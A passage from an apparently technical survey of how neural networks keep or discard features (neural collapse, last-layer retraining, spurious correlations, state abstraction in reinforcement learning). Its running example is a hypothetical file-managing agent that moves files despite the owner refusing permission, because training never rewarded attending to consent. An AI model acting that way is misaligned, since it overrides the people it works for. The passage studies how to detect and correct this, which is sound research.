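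To look for structure inside each cluster, the researchers first reduced the activations of its training images to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. Because t-SNE adjusts its scale to the local density, it can reveal gaps much smaller than the distance between clusters. They then split each cluster in two with k-means, which groups nearby points. They used the resulting ten groups as labels to train a linear classifier on the original activations rather than the two-dimensional ones.

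This classifier identified the ten original classes with more than 93% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Its accuracy was about the same as that of a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels, and comparable to that of a linear classifier trained on the same activations with the true labels. The researchers did use some outside knowledge: they specified that each merged class had two parts, and they matched groups to class names to maximize accuracy.

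Early in training, the activations for images of the same original class clustered together. Later, the merged labels brought the paired classes closer to each other. At the end of training, airplanes were still closer on average to other airplanes than to dogs, and the separation was visible even after 1,000 epochs. When Yang and colleagues instead randomly split each class in two, making 20 labels, the activations first formed ten clusters and then twenty, but a trace of the original ten remained.

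They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on four well-separated clusters of points that share two labels. After a set amount of gradient descent, points from the same cluster have far more similar activations than points from different clusters with the same label. The neurons respond more strongly to the average of each cluster than to the noise in individual points, which keeps the clusters apart. The theorem does not cover unlimited training.

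How much fine structure survives depends partly on how different the photographs are. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, which its creators grouped into 20 natural categories. In a ResNet-18 trained only on the categories, activations for bicycles and motorcycles mixed together, as did those for crabs and lobsters. Buses, pickup trucks and trains remained separate from the bicycles and motorcycles. Random groupings of the same 100 classes left much clearer subclusters. Network design and training settings also affect the result. Yang and colleagues did not see the fine structure in VGG, an older design without skip connections, and some learning rates and weight penalties produced more of it than others.

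The result shows that label clustering can leave a great deal of detail intact. Airplanes and dogs share little, though, so a network can hardly avoid computing different features for them. A granted request and a refused one might differ by a single word, so crabs and lobsters are probably a closer comparison for permission than airplanes and dogs.

### Images outside the training set

Neural collapse is a pattern in training examples, and Hui and colleagues asked whether it extends to new ones. They define weak test collapse as every new input mapping to one of the C class points, though perhaps the wrong one, and strong test collapse as every new input mapping to the point for its most probable class. Both definitions require the collapse to occur for training sets of any size, provided training continues long enough.

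Strong test collapse is unrealistic, because it would mean that a network trained on ten examples had learned the best possible classifier. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, because added layers could replace the activations with a code for the network's decision, mapping every input to one of C points. The new last layer would contain no detail within the predicted classes, but the earlier layers would be unchanged.

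In their experiments, networks often collapsed on the training set but did not collapse on the test set in either sense. Larger training sets tightened the clusters of test images and loosened those of training images. A distinction that has nearly vanished from the activations of training examples may therefore be easier to read from the activations of new examples. This may have contributed to the 93% accuracy on test images in the merged-label experiment, but it cannot fully explain that result, since the ten groups came from the activations of training images.

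Hui and colleagues also point out that many models are trained on huge datasets for less than one full pass. These models do not fit their training data completely and so do not show neural collapse, yet they can match the accuracy of networks that do. Explanations based on neural collapse therefore apply most directly to classifiers trained on the same examples many times.

### Tight clusters and low information

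Clustering is often treated as a sign that a network has discarded information about its input. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, tested this on about 500 models with eight architectures, including transformers. They measured clustering with a statistic that Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, had introduced. For two classes with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances Var₁ and Var₂, it is

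V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2·‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²),

averaged over all pairs of classes. A small V means tight, well-separated clusters.

A toy model shows why V and mutual information can disagree. Each input has two activations, which are the sum of a class centre, an offset specific to that input and random noise. The offset has standard deviation s in each activation and the noise has standard deviation n. The offset distinguishes inputs within a class, and the noise hides it. The information about the input beyond its label is

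I(X;T|Y) = log₂(1 + s²/n²) bits.

The information depends on the ratio of s to n, whereas V depends on the sum of their squares. The table gives both quantities for two classes whose centres are 2 apart.

| Offset s | Noise n | I(X;T\|Y) in bits | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.505 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 13.3 | 0.005 |

With s = 0.1 and n = 1, the noise obscures the offsets and the classes overlap. With s = 0.01 and n = 0.1, the layer carries the same very small amount of information, but its clusters are a hundred times tighter by this measure. With s = 0.1 and n = 0.001, the clusters are equally tight but carry more than 13 bits about the input.

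Half of the experiments used the conditional entropy bottleneck, in which a network learns how much noise to add to each input's representation. Across these models, the rank correlation between mutual information and V, which is low when clusters are tight, was −0.75 on training data and −0.83 on test data. Models with tighter clusters therefore tended to carry more information about the input. Putting more weight on prediction reduced the noise, which tightened the clusters and preserved more information.

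The other models multiplied their activations by random noise of fixed strength, and the researchers added a term to the loss that encouraged or discouraged clustering. The correlation was weaker, at −0.46 on training data, and its sign depended on the training set-up. Adilova and colleagues compared three cases, in which it was −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37. They suspect that how well the networks generalise affects both quantities, but have not tested this. The figures also depend on how they estimated mutual information.

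The toy model can also account for the earlier finding by Goldfeld's team that information fell as clusters tightened. If the noise is fixed and training shrinks the offsets, both information and V fall. When the noise grows instead and the offsets stay fixed, information falls while V rises.

An investigator who wants to rule out that a layer contains permission can use I(X;T|Y), but not V alone. Permission is part of the input, so I(B;T|Y) cannot exceed I(X;T|Y), which is only 0.014 bits. The layer can therefore hold almost no information about permission beyond what the label gives. A V of 0.005 does not establish this unless the investigator also knows the noise.

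### Whether clustering helps with new tasks

Galanti and colleagues argue that collapse explains why a classifier's features often work on classes it wasn't trained on. Suppose someone has n labelled examples of each of k new classes and assigns each further input to the class with the nearest mean. They prove that the expected error is at most 16·(k − 1)·V·(1 + 1/n), where V is the value for a pair of the new classes. For two classes with five examples per class and V = 0.005, the bound is 9.6%.

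They also gave conditions under which V should be small for new classes. The training set must contain many classes with many examples each, the new classes must come from the same distribution as the training classes, and the network must keep the class means apart. They trained networks on 5 to 60 classes and tested them on others. More training classes gave tighter clusters for the new classes and better accuracy from five examples, although the clusters for the training classes became looser.

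Galanti and colleagues say that collapse generalises to new data. Hui and colleagues disagree, largely because they define "collapse" more strictly. Galanti's team showed that V decreases on new data, and further with more training data. Hui and colleagues require the spread to vanish at any fixed training set size, which V did not do.

They disagree more directly about transfer, the reuse of features on another task. Hui and colleagues describe experiments in which more collapse on the training data led to worse performance on a downstream task. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to reconcile this with Galanti's results by separating collapse on the new task's data from collapse on the original training data.

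One experiment used ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-100 with varying amounts of image distortion. Networks whose activations clustered more tightly by CIFAR-10 label transferred better to CIFAR-10 and to datasets of aircraft, textures and pets. On the original training data, by contrast, more variation within classes went with better transfer until the features became too diverse. Random features are very diverse and transfer badly. The correlation on new data is partly circular, because tight clusters for the new labels make the new classes easy to separate, and transfer accuracy measures how well they can be separated.

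Whether a classifier's representation separates classes it was not trained to distinguish depends on how they relate to the training classes. A new species of bird can form its own cluster among the clusters for familiar species. The distinction between permitted and refused moves instead divides a single training class, "move the file", whose examples training has pulled together. Galanti's theorem gives no reason to expect those two groups to separate, and collapse on the training data makes separation less likely.

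### Transfer against detection

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, built networks with one weakly collapsed layer and one strongly collapsed layer. They reduced collapse in the encoder, the main part of each network, by adding a loss term that pushed each representation away from its nearest neighbour. They followed the encoder with a two-layer projector whose weights were fixed in the symmetrical pattern that neural collapse produces. They trained the networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested the weakly and strongly collapsed layers on eight other datasets.

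Transfer error is the error rate of a small classifier trained on one layer's activations to classify examples from a new dataset. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that the network accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. ViT-Tiny is a small vision transformer.

| Network and layer | NC1 | Transfer error (%) | Detection error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
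| VGG17, encoder | 2.175 | 41.85 | 87.62 |
| VGG17, projector | 0.393 | 66.36 | 65.10 |
| ResNet18, encoder | 1.762 | 47.72 | 86.17 |
| ResNet18, projector | 0.341 | 63.08 | 69.70 |
| ViT-Tiny, encoder | 5.769 | 52.63 | 90.89 |
| ViT-Tiny, projector | 2.748 | 63.53 | 83.16 |

In all three networks, the more collapsed layer was worse for transfer and better for detection. But the two layers also differ in depth, how they were built and how the loss constrained them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of collapse.

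Comparisons that change one component are more informative, and two by Harun and colleagues fit the trade-off. When they replaced the encoder's group normalisation with batch normalisation, a different way of rescaling activations, the encoder's NC1 fell from 2.175 to 1.401 and its transfer error rose from 41.85% to 51.96%. When they trained the projector's weights instead of fixing them, NC1 rose from 0.393 to 0.498 and detection error rose from 65.1% to 74.0%.

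In other comparisons, more collapse did not go with better detection. A projector with one layer instead of two was slightly more collapsed, with an NC1 of 0.375, but its detection error was 87.37%. A ViT-Tiny without the added components was also more collapsed than the projector, with an NC1 of 2.467 against 2.748, but its error in detecting unfamiliar images was higher, at 90.17% against 83.16%. Collapse therefore seems to be one of several influences on detection.

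### Unfamiliar inputs in familiar places

Other work attributes detection failures to a different kind of collapse. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied networks whose features feed a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain further from its training data. They showed that without constraints, training can cause what they call feature collapse, in which inputs far from the training data get the same features as familiar ones. The Gaussian process then makes high-confidence predictions for those inputs because they are close to the training data in feature space.

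Neural collapse describes how tightly the training examples cluster, while feature collapse describes where unfamiliar inputs land. Tight clusters leave more empty space between them, which makes an unfamiliar input that lands there easier to detect, but one that lands inside a cluster looks familiar however tight the cluster is.

The two findings are compatible because tightening the clusters can improve average detection while some unfamiliar inputs, possibly most, remain undetectable from that layer. The figures from Harun and colleagues are consistent with this, since even their best projector accepted 65% of unfamiliar images. Some of these images may have landed outside the clusters, because the detection score depends on the size of the network's class outputs rather than on distance to a cluster.

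If permission never varied in training and the agent's last layer copies only A, the first refusal of permission produces exactly the same activations in that layer as a permitted request for the same task, so a detector reading the layer cannot distinguish the two.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' remedy is to make the network roughly preserve distances. If two inputs differ by some amount, their activations must differ by at least a fixed fraction of that amount. This also rules out complete neural collapse, because two different images with the same label can no longer have identical activations. It does not guarantee that a small difference in the input, such as one changed word, will stand out in the activations.

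In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose a related explanation of why detectors based on class outputs work as well as they do. They suggest that these detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A picture of a strange animal gets a low score because it activates few of the features the network has learned. If the picture also contains a familiar object, the score rises and the detector can miss the strange animal.

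This would matter for the file-managing agent because a refused request contains nearly everything a permitted one does, such as a file, a destination and a reason for the move. If the hypothesis is right, those familiar parts could keep the score high, and the detector would not register the refusal.

### Different meanings, same activations

A network can also produce the same activations for inputs that differ in what the label is supposed to capture, so its answer stays the same despite a change that matters to a person. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with ordinary adversarial examples, in which a tiny change that means nothing to a person alters the network's answer.

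One experiment used networks that can run backwards, so the final activations determine the input completely. The researchers divided these activations into the class outputs, which decide the label, and the rest. They then combined the class outputs from one image with the remaining activations from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the class outputs of the first. This worked for handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs.

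Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem partly to cross-entropy, which rewards class outputs that contain enough information to predict the label but does not require them to reflect every feature related to the label. As a remedy, they trained a second classifier to predict the label from the remaining activations, and trained the main network to make that classifier fail. This pushes information about the label out of the remaining activations and into the class outputs.

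The same failure can occur with permission when it is redundant in training, because class outputs that depend only on the task then fit every training example. If permission for a move the task requires were later refused, those outputs would stay the same, even though the agent should no longer make the move. In an invertible network, the other activations in the same layer would still encode the refusal, but the agent's decision does not depend on them.

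## Retraining the last layer to recover unused features

The last layer of a network is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each activation it receives by a weight and adds up the results. If an agent ignores refusals only because those weights are wrong, retraining them could correct its behaviour without changing the earlier layers.

To test whether a network represents features it doesn't use, researchers train it on data in which a misleading feature always or nearly always coincides with the feature that should determine the answer. They then freeze every layer except the last and fit a new last layer to a small set of examples in which the two features don't coincide. If the new layer's predictions are correct, the frozen layers represented the neglected feature, even though the original network used it little or not at all.

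Suppose permission was redundant in the file-managing agent's training. The agent's last layer receives a, which is 1 if the task requires moving the file and −1 if it doesn't, and b, which is 1 if the owner permits the move and −1 if the owner refuses. The agent moves the file if 3a + b is positive. When the owner refuses a move that the task requires, the sum is 3 − 1 = 2, so the agent still moves the file. Fitting a new last layer to episodes that include such refusals, labelled by permission, can set the weight on a to zero.

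Retraining the last layer fails if the earlier layers have already combined the two features. Suppose the last layer receives only one activation, 3a + b, where a and b are each 1 or −1 and b represents permission. The four possible values (4, 2, −2 and −4) still determine both bits, but a linear layer with a threshold can read permission correctly in at most three of the four cases. As with other linear probes, failure therefore does not prove that the information is gone.

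### Birds on the wrong background

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) applied the method to Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training images, so a network that relied on the background alone would classify most of them correctly but get the mismatched ones wrong.

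The researchers trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy was 98.1%, but its accuracy was only 74.9% on the worst group, which is whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the network classifies least accurately.

They then took a separate set of images, discarded some so that the four combinations were equally common, and recorded the activations entering the last layer. They fitted a logistic regression to these activations, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. They repeated the fit with ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell to 94.2%. Group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group, reached 91.4%, but it requires a group label for every training image.

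The small balanced set could not have taught the network to recognise birds by itself. When the researchers used it to train every layer from scratch, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%. They also found that the network's output for an image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. This means the network processed the two features almost independently, like the agent that computes 3a + b, which helps to explain why new weights in the last layer were enough.

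Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test on three other datasets. In CelebA, the network identifies blond hair in celebrity photographs, and the misleading feature is sex. In MultiNLI, it classifies how one sentence relates to another, and the misleading feature is negation. In CivilComments, it identifies toxic comments, and the misleading feature is any mention of groups such as women or Muslims. In a further test, the researchers removed the rare combinations, here called counterexamples, from the data used to train the earlier layers and used them only to fit the new last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

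| Dataset | Ordinary training | New last layer | Ordinary training without counterexamples | New last layer on that network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 31.9 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 21.7 | 89.0 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 66.0 | 73.0 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 8.4 | 66.5 |

Without the counterexamples, the retrained networks lost less than four points on any dataset. But removing them makes the neglected feature fully redundant only in Waterbirds, where the background then predicts every label. In CelebA and MultiNLI, the neglected feature helps a network fit the labels throughout training. CelebA still contains many women with blond hair and many without, so a network cannot fit the labels from sex alone and has to learn hair colour. About 92% of the sentence pairs in MultiNLI contain no negation, so a network cannot rely on negation instead of understanding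 the sentences.

### What pretraining contributes

On Waterbirds, the bird features came mostly from pretraining on ImageNet, whose labels distinguish many species of bird. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a last layer to a network trained only on ImageNet, and its worst-group accuracy was 88.7%. When they instead trained a network on Waterbirds from random weights and then retrained its last layer, worst-group accuracy was only 53.9%, little better than guessing. They attribute the low accuracy to the dataset's small size.

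The Waterbirds result is therefore mainly evidence that a network can retain features it has already learned. Pretraining had rewarded the network for recognising birds, and further training on labels that the background could predict did not erase that ability. This is relevant to an agent built on a pretrained model, because the model may already represent permission before anyone rewards the agent for moving files. The result does not show that an agent would learn to represent permission during training that never required it.

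Pretraining mattered less on CelebA. A network trained from random weights reached 85.0% with a new last layer, compared with 73.1% for ImageNet features alone, but predicting the training labels here did require hair colour.

### Decoding a feature from a network that scores zero

To study networks without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues used Dominoes, images with one picture stacked above another, similar to the digits above vehicles that Shah and colleagues had used. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the misleading feature. The bottom half determines the label and shows one of two classes that are harder to tell apart: 7 or 9, coat or dress, or car or truck. The top digit agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

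At 100% agreement, the networks followed the top digit completely and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A logistic regression on their activations could still tell 7s from 9s with about 99% accuracy and coats from dresses with high accuracy, but it did much worse on cars and trucks. Shah and colleagues had tested only which feature the networks used, so these results do not contradict theirs.

A comparison with networks trained on the top digits alone weakens part of this result. The researchers fitted a new last layer to these networks using the full images. Although the networks had never processed a coat or a truck before this step, they scored 92.5% on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles. The clothing and vehicle scores were about as good as those of the network trained on both halves with 100% agreement. Training on both halves clearly made the neglected feature easier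 to recover only for 7s and 9s.

At 95% and 99% agreement, the neglected feature was easier to decode in all three datasets than this comparison can explain. But learning it could also improve the network's predictions during training. With equally common labels and 95% agreement, the bottom half adds 0.29 bits of information about the label beyond what the top digit provides. It adds 0.08 bits at 99% and none at 100%. The strongest results therefore concern features that still improve prediction, and the evidence is more mixed for fully redundant ones.

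Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar result with coloured digits, which they sorted into five classes, each with its own colour. When colour always matched the class, worst-group accuracy was 0%, and training a new last layer raised it to 77.3%. A network trained without the colour correlation scored 94.5%, so the new layer recovered most, but not all, of the lost accuracy.

### Recovery in an unfamiliar domain

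Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked whether networks fail on unfamiliar kinds of input because their features are poor or because the last layer combines good features badly. A network might, for example, learn to name objects in photographs and paintings but fail to name them in sketches.

One study trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks on several domains, froze the features and fitted a new last layer to data that included examples from the test domain. This setup is described as "cheating" because the usual test forbids training on any data from that domain. On other examples from the test domain, accuracy was about 10–15% higher than with the best existing methods. It usually matched the accuracy of a whole network trained with the same access to the test domain, and sometimes exceeded it, although on a few domains it fell about 5%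 short.

Pretrained features alone did not guarantee good results, so training on the other domains had helped. The labels in those domains always depended on the object shown, so training had rewarded the relevant features from the start. The experiment shows that the last layer can be the main obstacle to using features in a new setting, but it provides less evidence about distinctions that training never rewarded.

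Even for features that ImageNet training rewards, a new last layer may recover only part of what full training can achieve. Standard image networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often a ResNet-50 classified such images by shape. Fitting a new last layer to images with scrambled textures raised the rate from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on those images gives 81.4%.

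### When training favours the misleading feature

Ordinary training can also make a neglected feature harder to recover. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, argue that whether this happens depends on how noisily each feature predicts the training label. They study a two-layer linear network trained to predict a number. This target equals a signal s from the neglected feature plus noise with variance c. In training, the misleading feature equals the target plus independent noise with variance m. At test time, it is only that independent noise.

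The best prediction in training gives the neglected feature a weight of

w = m/(c + m),

and the misleading feature the remaining weight, 1 − w. If the neglected feature is the less noisy of the two, it gets most of the weight.

Suppose the first layer passes on only this one combination. After training it equals w·s plus (1 − w) times the misleading feature's noise. To recover s, a new last layer must multiply the combination by 1/w, which also multiplies the noise by (1 − w)/w = c/m. The noise then has variance (c/m)²·m = c²/m. Adding the unavoidable error c gives an expected squared error of

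c + c²/m = c·(1 + c/m).

If c is a tenth of m, the error is 10% above the minimum. If c is four times m, the error is five times the minimum, though a smaller multiplier would reduce it somewhat. Ye and colleagues prove that when c is less than m, the error after long training is at most 1 + c/m times the minimum. When c is greater than m, they prove a lower bound on the error that is above the minimum.

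A test of the prediction used image networks pretrained on ImageNet, with some of the data deliberately mislabelled. It compared the accuracy of a new last layer fitted before ordinary training with that of one fitted afterwards. On Dominoes images where the photograph was the neglected feature and the digit was the misleading one, training raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points when the photograph was the more reliable guide. As the photograph became less reliable and the digit more reliable, this gain turned into a loss that reached 12 points.

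On Waterbirds, where 5% of backgrounds mismatched the label, training improved worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points when all the bird labels were correct. Training already lowered that accuracy when 6% of the bird labels were wrong, and at 10% it lowered it by 5.5 points. So with these wrong labels, training made the bird features less recoverable than they had been in the pretrained network, rather than just leaving them unused. Hermann and Lampinen saw a similar loss for planted redundant features.

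So a reward that contradicts permission more often than it contradicts the task could degrade what the file-managing agent learned about permission in pretraining. To keep the labels from altering some pretrained features, Ye and colleagues selected the directions in which the pretrained activations varied most, froze them as a quarter of the final features, and trained the rest. With 10% of bird labels wrong, a new last layer then reached 92.4%, compared with 87.6% after ordinary training.

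### Features learned too weakly

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) agree that ordinary training learns both kinds of feature, but they show in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that it learns the misleading one faster when that feature correlates more strongly with the label. They then analyse IRMv1, which uses data from several environments to favour features whose relation to the label stays constant. In their simplified network, IRMv1 strengthens such a feature if ordinary training has already learned it well, but weakens it further if training has barely learned it.

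This theorem does not cover a last layer fitted to counterexamples. Chen and colleagues also ran experiments with frozen features, using coloured digits whose colour predicted the label better than their shape did. IRMv1 reached 59.8% accuracy on features from ordinary training and 70.6% on features from their own method, which repeatedly trains the network on examples it still gets wrong while preserving what it has learned. When shape was the better predictor, the figures were 73.8% and 82.3%, so shape's greater reliability did not guarantee that ordinary training learned it well enough.

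Their results on larger datasets are less clear. Retraining the last layer raised tumour-detection accuracy on tissue images from 74.3% to 95.1%, but lowered the score on wildlife photographs from 28.2 to 23.2. Replacing ordinary features with those from their method improved the scores after retraining by at most 1.6 points across five datasets. Poorly learned features clearly limited performance on the coloured digits, but these experiments do not show that they were the main limit elsewhere.

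### Working with fewer counterexamples

Collecting counterexamples takes a lot of work, and *FairDropout* (2025) notes that labelling the groups in a large dataset by hand requires expertise in the task. Some earlier experiments suggested an easier option, because a new last layer improved worst-group accuracy even when the researchers fitted it to held-out data with the same imbalance as the training set.

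Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that the improvement in worst-group accuracy depended on how well the groups were balanced in the held-out set. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy sharply when the held-out set was better balanced than the training data, but gave no improvement when the balance was the same. They had first suspected that neural collapse biased the original last layer towards the common groups, and that held-out examples, which had not collapsed, corrected this bias. But collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training on four standard datasets.

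Hill and colleagues found that two methods that appear not to need group labels balance the groups indirectly. One of them, automatic feature reweighting, weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γ·p), where p is the probability that the original network gives to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts 30 times as much as an example of the same class with p = 0.95. Because the network tends to fail on counterexamples, they get more weight without anyone identifying them. The held-out data must still contain counterexamples. If permission matches the task in every held-out episode, there are no refusals of required moves for the method to emphasise.

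Another approach is to whiten the activations before fitting the last layer, as Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) do in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. Standard fitting favours small weights, and a feature with a large variance needs only a small weight to affect the output, so the fitted layer tends to rely on it. Whitening removes this advantage by transforming the activations so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Whitening requires no knowledge of which feature is misleading.

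In a synthetic test, the misleading feature agreed with the label in 90% of examples and was five times as large as the neglected one. Whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there were fewer irrelevant noise features than training examples. Holstege and colleagues derive formulas for the weights in cases with more noise features than examples. On a common scale, the formulas give the neglected feature a weight of 0.97 and the misleading one 0.02. As agreement approaches 100%, both weights approach 0.50, so the two features cancel out whenever they conflict. Whitening can therefore work well with only a few counterexamples, but it needs some to favor the neglected feature.

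Rosenfeld and colleagues also whitened each training domain separately to improve predictions without data from the test domain. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday object images, this raised accuracy by about three points in each of the four domains. They point out that nobody can know how to use a type of variation that has never appeared in the data.

Some methods use a description of the task instead of counterexamples. In *$A^2$* (2026), a language model generates a list of features that are likely to help or mislead, based on this description. The method then strengthens or suppresses the corresponding directions in the image representation. This avoids collecting counterexamples, but it can only correct for misleading features that the language model lists.

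Recovery therefore requires someone, or some other source of knowledge, to identify the distinction or supply data in which it varies. A developer who suspects that the file-managing agent follows the task and ignores the owner can write requests in which the owner refuses a move that the task requires, and fit a new last layer to them. Training a probe for deception requires examples of honest and deceptive behaviour for the same reason. But the agent may also have learned to move files only during working hours, because all its training requests arrived then. If nobody has noticed, the developer has no reason to collect requests from other hours and retrain the last layer on them, even though the layer's inputs may contain everything needed to correct the behaviour.

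## Reinforcement learning and what agents represent beyond the reward

An agent trained by reinforcement learning observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible over time. The target, Y, is therefore the reward, rather than the correct label a classifier gets for each training example.

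Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell which features are relevant. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues point out in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) that a feature matters if it affects the present reward or anything that affects later rewards. For example, picking up a key may earn nothing at the time but let the agent open a chest for a reward later. The agent's behaviour also determines its training data, so if it never enters a room, it cannot learn how anything inside affects the reward.

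Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives the reward R(s,a) and reaches state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). A reward that arrives t steps later counts γᵗ times as much, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The optimal action value, Q*(s,a), is the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. Some algorithms train a network to estimate action values, while others train it to choose actions directly.

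### States that an agent can treat as the same

A state abstraction sorts states into groups, and the agent treats all the states in a group alike. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought earlier proposals into one framework with five kinds of abstraction, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises it. The table below defines four of the five. The fifth preserves the value of every action under every policy (a rule for choosing actions).

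Suppose a robot starts in a hall. Going forward takes it into a private room, and going forward again takes it to a charging station, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Going back from the room returns it to the hall, and going back in the hall leaves it where it is. A sign visible from everywhere shows whether the owner permits the robot to enter the room. Permission varies between episodes but doesn't affect rewards or movement. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, going forward is worth 0.9 in the hall and 1 in the room, and going back is worth 0.81 in both, whatever the sign shows.

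All four abstractions merge the permitted and forbidden versions of each location. Even bisimulation, the strictest, merges them because it compares only rewards and the groups that the robot reaches next, not how the sign looks.

Now suppose a guard in the hall penalizes the robot by 0.05 whenever it comes back out of a room it was forbidden to enter. Going back is then worth 0.76 if the sign forbids entry and still 0.81 if it permits it. The best behaviour is unchanged, since the robot gains nothing by going back, but the abstractions no longer agree.

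| Abstraction | What the states in a group share | Hall, permitted and forbidden | Room, permitted and forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | For every action, the reward and the chances of reaching each group | Separate | Separate |
| Q* | The optimal value of every action | Merged | Separate |
| a* | The best action and its value | Merged | Merged |
| π* | The best action | Merged | Merged |

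Bisimulation separates the two hall states because going forward from them leads to room states in different groups. The π* abstraction merges the hall with the room because going forward is best in both.

Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world with a similar pattern, in which each state consists of a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. Changing the counter always carries a penalty of 1, while the penalty for changing the colour depends on the current colour. The Q* abstraction keeps the colour and the position, a* keeps only the position, and π* keeps only X. All three drop the counter, which affects no action's value.

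An agent that plans with only the X coordinate does badly in the full task, even though the merged states share a best action. Merging the states mixes up their values, so the agent can't work out which action is best. Li and colleagues proved that planning with any of the other abstractions gives an optimal policy. An agent can therefore use the a* abstraction, which ignores permission even when the guard is present, without losing any reward.

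In a deterministic world like the robot's, the coarsest form of each abstraction is the minimal sufficient representation for a different target. For π* the target is the best action, for Q* it is the optimal value of every action, and for bisimulation it is the rewards that would follow every possible sequence of actions. Whether permission is relevant therefore depends on which target training uses, even when the reward function stays the same.

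The choice also affects what an agent can reuse if the task changes. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call a representation reward-predictive if it can be used to predict the reward after any sequence of actions. In one example, an agent moves around a 3×3 grid and earns a reward for entering the right-hand column. A reward-predictive representation can merge the three cells in each column, leaving three states.

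Lehnert and Littman show that such a representation works for new tasks with different rewards and movements, as long as the merged states are still equivalent. A task that rewards reaching the top row would break this condition. Suppose the robot's owner starts to penalise unauthorised entry. A reward-predictive representation learned with the guard present still separates permitted from forbidden states, but the coarsest one learned without the guard has merged them.

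### Discarding reward-irrelevant detail on purpose

Some methods train a network to perform this merging. Zhang and colleagues wanted agents to learn control from camera images, most of which show things that do not affect the task, such as clouds and buildings. Exact bisimulation is impractical here because the smallest difference in reward separates two states. They therefore used a bisimulation metric, which measures how different two states are:

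d(sᵢ,sⱼ) = maxₐ [(1 − c)·|R(sᵢ,a) − R(sⱼ,a)| + c·W(P(·|sᵢ,a), P(·|sⱼ,a); d)].

The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of future differences. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. The definition is recursive because W measures the distance between states with d.

Without the guard, the distance between permitted and forbidden states is zero. With the guard and c = 0.9, it is 0.026 in the room and 0.024 in the hall, compared with 0.19 between the permitted hall and the permitted room. A weakly relevant distinction therefore remains, but as a small distance.

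The maximum over actions makes this metric hard to compute from images, so Zhang and colleagues compare only the rewards and transitions that occur under the agent's current policy. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control, takes pairs of observations from the agent's experience, encodes them as zᵢ and zⱼ, and minimises

(‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ·W₂(P̂ᵢ, P̂ⱼ))².

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the rewards received, and P̂ᵢ and P̂ⱼ are a learned model's predictions of the next encodings. The loss pulls two encodings together if they lead to similar rewards and similar predicted next encodings. Training alternates between the encoder, the prediction model and the policy.

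Without the maximum, the distance between permitted and forbidden states falls to zero once the robot always goes forward, because it never meets the guard. Occasional exploratory steps back would keep the distance only slightly above zero.

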